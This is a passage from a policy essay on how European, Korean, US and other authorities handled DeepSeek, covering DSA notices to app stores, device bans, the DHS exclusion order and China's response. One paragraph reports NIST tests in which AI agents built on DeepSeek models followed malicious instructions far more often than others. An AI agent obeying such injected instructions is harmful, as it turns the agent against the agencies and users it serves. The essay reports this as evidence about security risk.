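| Article 16 notice | The app store | No | Sent on 27 June 2025; both stores declined to block |
| Article 20 complaint | The app store, under the supervision of qualified staff | No | Planned, according to the 2025 annual report |
| Article 21 dispute settlement | A certified independent body | No | Mentioned as a possible later step |
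| Article 9 order | A court or authority with the necessary legal power | Yes | Not used |

There seem to be no public reports that Berlin has since filed the complaint or that either company has reversed its refusal. Platforms must accept complaints for at least six months after a decision. Both refusals appear in a report covering the period to the end of December 2025, so if the stores allowed only the minimum, the deadline passed by the end of June 2026.

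Berlin could also have turned to the regulators that enforce the DSA against the app stores. Both stores are classed as very large online platforms, which the European Commission supervises together with the national regulator where the company is based. For Apple and Google, that is the Irish regulator, so the German agency that Kamp informed was not the main one. A DSA regulator could examine whether Apple and Google handled the notice carefully and without arbitrariness, but only data protection authorities and courts could rule on whether DeepSeek had broken the GDPR.

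### Should app stores decide privacy disputes?

Christakis objects mainly that the notices make Apple and Google judge complicated GDPR disputes. The stores have neither an authority's power to investigate DeepSeek nor a court's independence. They also have an incentive to remove an app whenever a regulator suggests they could be liable, since they lose little by dropping one free app. A developer whose app is removed this way has to argue with the store, even though a public authority made the accusation.

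DOT Europe (2025), an industry group, made a similar complaint in its response to the EDPB's draft guidelines on the two laws. It named the Berlin authority as part of an "emerging trend" and asked the EDPB to make clear that the DSA is not a "shortcut" for enforcing data protection law. It also wanted the one-stop shop to remain central in cross-border cases. The one-stop shop would not have helped with DeepSeek, which has no lead authority.

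Kamp's office defends the notice as a pragmatic way to address serious privacy violations by using the EU's digital laws together. It points to the growing volume of data going to China and intends to keep examining such cases. The office first asked DeepSeek to comply and went to the app stores only after the company refused. If the alternative was a fine that would never be paid, it was sensible to turn to the companies that control distribution in Germany.

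Apple and Google refused the Berlin regulator's request to block DeepSeek. Fears that app stores would automatically remove apps at a regulator's request therefore look exaggerated, at least for an app this prominent. A developer with fewer users and less press coverage might fare worse. The refusals also raise the opposite concern, that two private companies can leave a regulator's finding without effect.

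Christakis also warns that notices could split the EU's single market, with an app "illegal" in one country and acceptable in another. This is a real drawback, but the notices would not be its main cause. National authorities already disagreed about DeepSeek before anyone used the DSA against it. Italy had banned it, while Ireland had only asked questions.

He proposes instead that regulators should use the GDPR's powers for companies that have an EU presence or cooperate. For uncooperative companies with no EU base, regulators could, as a last resort, send the platform a binding order under Article 9 of the Digital Services Act. The platform or the developer could then challenge the order in court, where a judge would settle the privacy question.

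This is the better procedure, but it may not have been open to Kamp. Article 9 sets out what an order must contain and how a platform must respond, but the power to issue the order has to come from another law. The GDPR's corrective powers apply mainly to the organisation that processes the data and any company processing it on that organisation's behalf, and Apple and Google are neither for DeepSeek's chats. Unless German law fills this gap, an order to the stores could have failed in court on that point alone.

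### The EDPB's guidelines on the two laws

The EDPB released the first version of its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2025) for consultation in September 2025, less than three months after Berlin's notices. The section on Article 16 is mainly about the personal data that notices contain. For example, a platform should let people give their names when they report something but should not normally require it.

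The draft supports part of Christakis's proposal. It recognises that a data protection authority may issue an order against specific illegal content under data protection law, and that Article 9 would then apply. Its example is an order to delete personal data after a company has ignored an erasure request. That case is much simpler than DeepSeek's, because the unlawful data is the content itself and the order can identify it. The EDPB also wrote that it did not aim to interpret the DSA as such, which is a task for the DSA's regulators and the courts. On that view, deciding whether an app that breaches the GDPR counts as illegal content is not the EDPB's role.

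The consultation drew 33 responses, more than half of them from companies and business associations. The EDPB (2026) lists the main changes it made after the consultation. In the section on notices, these concern identifying the people who submit notices, as a safeguard against misuse, and the conditions for automated content moderation. The list does not include the clarification DOT Europe wanted, that the DSA is not a shortcut for privacy enforcement.

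The EDPB adopted the final version of its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* on 17 September 2026. The summary calls on privacy and DSA regulators to consult each other when one has to examine a company's conduct under the other's law. Kamp had informed Germany's DSA regulator before she sent the notices. Full consultation would arguably have included the Irish regulator and the European Commission, which supervise the two stores and could have told her how they interpret "illegal content".

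## Privacy measures compared with bans on government devices

Berlin's privacy regulator could not remove DeepSeek from people's phones without Apple's and Google's help. Governments can ban apps from their own devices directly, and several had done so with DeepSeek within three weeks of R1's release.

| Government | Date | Who decided | What the ban covers | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
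| Taiwan | 31 January 2025 | Ministry of Digital Affairs | Government agencies, state schools, state-owned companies and critical infrastructure | Data crossing the border and possible leaks |
| Texas | 31 January 2025 | Governor | State-issued devices | "Data-harvesting AI" and Chinese espionage |
| Australia | 4 February 2025 | Head of the Department of Home Affairs | Federal government systems and mobile devices | Unacceptable security risk |
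| South Korea | Early February 2025 | Foreign, trade and defence ministries, each for itself | The ministries' own computers | Data collection and possible leaks |
| Netherlands | Early February 2025 | Central government | Civil servants' use of the app | Policy on countries that run offensive cyber programmes |
| New York | 10 February 2025 | Governor | State-managed devices and networks | Foreign surveillance and censorship |

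Virginia followed New York a day later with a ban that included contract staff, according to Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025), which is also the source for the details of the Texas and New York bans.

Governments gave different reasons for broadly similar bans. Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, stressed that his government was responding to a security risk and not to DeepSeek's Chinese origin. According to Introl's *DeepSeek Bans Spread Across Governments as Security Concerns Mount*, the Dutch government applied an existing policy on "countries with an offensive cyber program", so its ban did depend on the app's country of origin. In a notice that week, South Korea's interior ministry urged agencies to be cautious with ChatGPT as well as DeepSeek.

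### The US order of July 2026

The US federal government took longer. Two members of Congress introduced a bill on 6 February 2025 to ban DeepSeek from all federal agencies, but individual agencies mostly made their own decisions for more than a year. In December 2025 Congress barred DeepSeek from the intelligence agencies' national security systems. AGORA's summary of the provision, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 6604*, lists exceptions for national security purposes and research.

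On 24 July 2026 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ordered civilian federal agencies to stop buying DeepSeek products and to remove any they already had. The order became public only on 19 October, when DHS filed it with the Federal Register, the government's official journal. *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* (Johnson, 2026) dates the order to 26 June. The July date is more likely to be right because Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) takes it from the order itself, and the Associated Press report in ABC News' *China defends DeepSeek after US ban of its AI from government systems* (2026) also gives late July.

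The legal basis is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which covers risks in government purchasing. The Act created a council chaired by a senior official from the White House budget office. Its members come from DHS, the Justice, Defense and Commerce departments, the office that oversees the intelligence agencies, and the government's central purchasing agency, according to a rule published on GovInfo, the federal document archive. According to Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025), anyone inside or outside government can refer a supplier to the council, which reviews public and non-public information and may recommend excluding the supplier. DHS then decides for civilian agencies, and other departments decide for the military and the intelligence agencies.

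The order covers DeepSeek, its affiliates, and "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations", but it does not apply to national security systems. Private companies and individuals can go on using DeepSeek, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026). Government contractors are a partial exception, because many of their contracts require them to watch for orders under the Act and to make reasonable inquiries about whether they use a banned product, according to Mondaq's *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion and Removal Order Against Acronis AG*. *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes third-party tools as a major tracking challenge, since an agency may not know which model a supplier's software uses.

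An agency that wants to keep a DeepSeek product can ask for an exception within 60 days of the order. It must give a "compelling justification", such as harm to a critical function, and describe any other ways of reducing the risk. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of DHS, decides whether to grant the exception. Johnson writes that agencies must apply 60 days in advance, which seems to be a misreading. If the 60 days ran from 24 July, they ended on 22 September, almost four weeks before suppliers could read the order in the Federal Register.

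Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary, gave mostly data-related reasons. He wrote that DeepSeek's servers are in China, where the law gives the government's cyber and intelligence services extensive access to private companies' infrastructure. Opening an account gives DeepSeek personal details and may let it track users through their devices. Prompts typed by officials or suppliers could send sensitive data to China and "produce actionable intelligence" on Americans or government programmes. Mullin also warned that the models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities".

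The malware warning has the weakest support. The Stochastic Parrot's *DeepSeek Order* (2026), an automated site's analysis of the order, found that the only research cited for the warning is a study of the iPhone app, and a badly secured app is not evidence of malware in a model. DHS had better evidence available from NIST, the US standards institute. In tests NIST published in September 2025, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) were about 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions when they ran on a DeepSeek model than on leading American ones. The order does not cite NIST's work, according to The Stochastic Parrot.

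### How bans and privacy measures differ

A device ban protects the government's own information, including its records on citizens, but does little to protect citizens when they use the chatbot themselves. A Dutch civil servant who cannot open DeepSeek at work can still use it at home, guided only by the privacy authority's warning. Privacy measures are meant to protect everyone who uses the app, and often people who don't, such as a job applicant whose CV a recruiter uploads.

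Ministers, governors and security officials impose device bans, and they answer to voters or to the government of the day. The GDPR, by contrast, requires data protection authorities to be independent of government, and South Korea's PIPC also makes its decisions independently. Regulators in Dublin and Berlin therefore didn't need a minister's approval to act against DeepSeek, and no minister could have offered to drop a case during negotiations with Beijing.

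A privacy regulator has to identify a legal rule and explain how the company broke it. Even when the company has to prove that it complied, as in Kamp's case, the dispute is still about a legal rule. A government needs only a risk to ban a product from its devices. Mullin qualified several main claims with "may", and DHS did not have to show that any official's prompt had reached Chinese intelligence. This is a reasonable standard for a buyer, who can turn down a product on suspicion alone, but it makes the decision hard for outsiders to check, because the council can rely on secret information and does not publish its recommendations.

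DeepSeek has some rights under the American procedure. According to Mondaq, the council notifies a company of its recommendation and gives it 30 days to respond, and the company can appeal an order to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of being notified. An appeal would probably be difficult. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* reports that the same court upheld the Defense Department's removal of the American AI company Anthropic from its supply chain on a broad reading of the Act.

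The biggest difference is whether the company can fix the problem. The PIPC gave DeepSeek a list of things to fix, and the app was back in the stores after 72 days. DHS gave it no comparable list. DeepSeek could repair its iPhone app, but it cannot change Chinese law, and the exceptions depend on whether an agency needs the product, not on whether the supplier has improved it. The Dutch policy is stricter still because it is based on the company's Chinese origin, which DeepSeek cannot change.

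Device bans work better than privacy measures, but only on the devices and networks a government controls. A ministry can block a website on its own network within hours, without cooperation from DeepSeek or an app store. The privacy regulators were trying to protect tens of millions of people, whose phones they did not control, from a company with no office in their countries.

South Korea used both kinds of measure at once. The ministries blocked DeepSeek while the PIPC was still waiting for answers to its first letter, and the app's return to the stores in April did not require them to unblock it. DeepSeek's changes addressed the PIPC's complaint about consent and disclosure, but a diplomat's prompt would still have gone to China. The two decisions are consistent because an official drafting a negotiating position risks disclosing far more sensitive information than a student asking for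 help with an essay.

### DeepSeek's models on a European server

The two kinds of measure differ most clearly when someone uses a DeepSeek model without using DeepSeek's service. Suppose a company in Frankfurt downloads the weights, the files of numbers that make up a model, and runs them on its own server to summarise customers' letters. No letter goes to China, so Kamp's objection to transfers doesn't apply.

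The GDPR still applies, but to the Frankfurt company, which has the same duties to its customers as it would with an American or French model. In a December 2024 opinion, the European Data Protection Board wrote that a company using someone else's model should make an appropriate assessment of whether the developer trained it on unlawfully processed personal data. Like many other developers, DeepSeek has published little about its training data, so a thorough check would be difficult.

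The US order does not bind the Frankfurt company either. But if the company offered its summarising tool to an American embassy, the order would very probably cover the tool, even though no data would leave Germany. The State Department is a civilian agency, and the tool is a third party's product that runs on a DeepSeek model.

The order's wording supports no stronger conclusion than "very probably". According to The Stochastic Parrot, the order never mentions "weights" and does not define "implementations". R1 1776, a version of R1 that the American company Perplexity retrained in 2025 to answer questions on topics censored in China, is a harder case. It can run on American servers, but it is still largely DeepSeek's model. A model that another company built from scratch and trained partly on R1's answers is harder still to classify. It contains none of DeepSeek's files, and it is unclear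 whether the company developed it "using DeepSeek implementations".

Most of Mullin's reasons do not apply to a DeepSeek model on someone else's server, because servers in China, account details and prompts sent abroad are all features of DeepSeek's own service. Only the warning about malware and vulnerabilities still applies, and it has the least evidence behind it. NIST's results suggest that letting a DeepSeek model act on its own inside a government network is a real risk, though an agency could test for that and limit what the model is allowed to do.

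One practical argument for the broad wording is that an agency buying software often can't tell whether the supplier runs a DeepSeek model itself or sends every prompt to DeepSeek, and a simple ban saves it from having to find out. That difficulty seems a good reason to make suppliers prove where the data goes, but it is a weaker reason to remove a model that an agency runs on its own machines.

### Is privacy enforcement security policy under another name?

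The regulators and the security officials often had the same concern. Mullin's point about the Chinese authorities' access to data was almost the same as the one Kamp had made a year earlier. Mullin also cited DeepSeek's privacy policy, which European regulators had started from. A sceptic could conclude that Europe's privacy authorities were carrying out a China policy with the legal tools available to them.

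European authorities have also enforced privacy rules against transfers of data to the United States, an ally, which is good evidence that the rules are not aimed only at China. The EU Court of Justice's *Schrems II* ruling struck down the arrangement that thousands of companies used to send data to the United States, because of American surveillance. Ireland's regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion in 2023 for transfers to the US, more than twice what it later fined TikTok for transfers to China. The Dutch authority that warned the public about DeepSeek had fined Uber €290 million in 2024, also for transfers to the US.

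The sceptic has a better argument about adequacy decisions. Since 2023 the United States has had one that covers companies in a certification scheme. It is the third such arrangement, and the court struck down the first two. The European Commission negotiates these decisions, and trade and diplomacy plainly affect how hard it tries. No one is negotiating one for China. An American chatbot company can therefore join the scheme, while DeepSeek has to show that its own safeguards hold up against Chinese law, which may be impossible. The privacy authorities' decisions reflect this difference, though the authorities did not create it.

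The Korean findings depend much less on geography. One of the four companies that secretly received users' data was American, and the breach would have been the same if all four had been based in the United States. The missing age check and the privacy policy that many Koreans couldn't read had nothing to do with China.

Privacy enforcement and security policy overlap heavily in the Berlin case but hardly at all in the Korean one. Kamp's complaint would be largely answered if an independent European company ran the chatbot in Frankfurt and nobody in China could reach the data. Moving the servers alone would not be enough, because the TikTok case concerned data that staff in China could view remotely. Even if a European company ran the chatbot, the Dutch and American device bans would stay, because the app would still come from China. In South Korea, the PIPC would have the same case against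 an American company that copied DeepSeek's early conduct, but no ministry would be likely to ban that company's app as a spying risk.

### China's objection

China responded to the US order the day after DHS made it public. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said China opposes "overstretching the concept of national security" and politicising technology and trade, according to Xinhua's *China slams U.S. ban on DeepSeek AI tools* (2026). The commerce ministry was harsher, calling the order discriminatory and national security a pretext for suppressing Chinese companies, according to Global Times' *China slams US' ban of DeepSeek from government systems* (2026). The ministry demanded that the US revoke the order and threatened "all necessary measures" against actions that substantively harm China's interests, but did not specify any measures. DeepSeek did not immediately respond to the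 Associated Press.

Parts of this objection are fair. DeepSeek is the only Chinese AI developer the order names, although Johnson notes that officials have similar worries about Moonshot and Alibaba. He also notes that some of Mullin's concerns about data collection would apply to American models. American policy on DeepSeek has also been political. In 2025 a government committee approved adding the company to the Entity List, which restricts exports of American technology to listed firms. OODA Loop's *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek* cites a June 2026 Reuters report that the administration was holding off to avoid tension with Beijing. That delay gives Beijing some reason to think that American officials could also impose a security measure for diplomatic reasons.

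But the delay weakens the charge of pretext. A government looking for excuses to hold back Chinese AI would be unlikely to have left DeepSeek off the list, or to have kept its order quiet for almost three months. The Act isn't reserved for Chinese companies either, since the first order under it was against Acronis, a Swiss software company. China also makes similar decisions. In 2023 it told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying chips from the American company Micron, citing security risks and publishing few details. Most governments seem to accept that a state may be selective about what runs on its own computers. The charge would be much stronger against a ban on private use.

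The commerce ministry also argued that China has laws to protect cybersecurity and personal data, and that Chinese AI companies obey the law wherever they operate. China's privacy law places real duties on companies, but it does not resolve the concern about the state, because another Chinese law requires organisations to assist the intelligence services. DeepSeek's own admission to the PIPC about its launch suggests that the company did not always obey local law.
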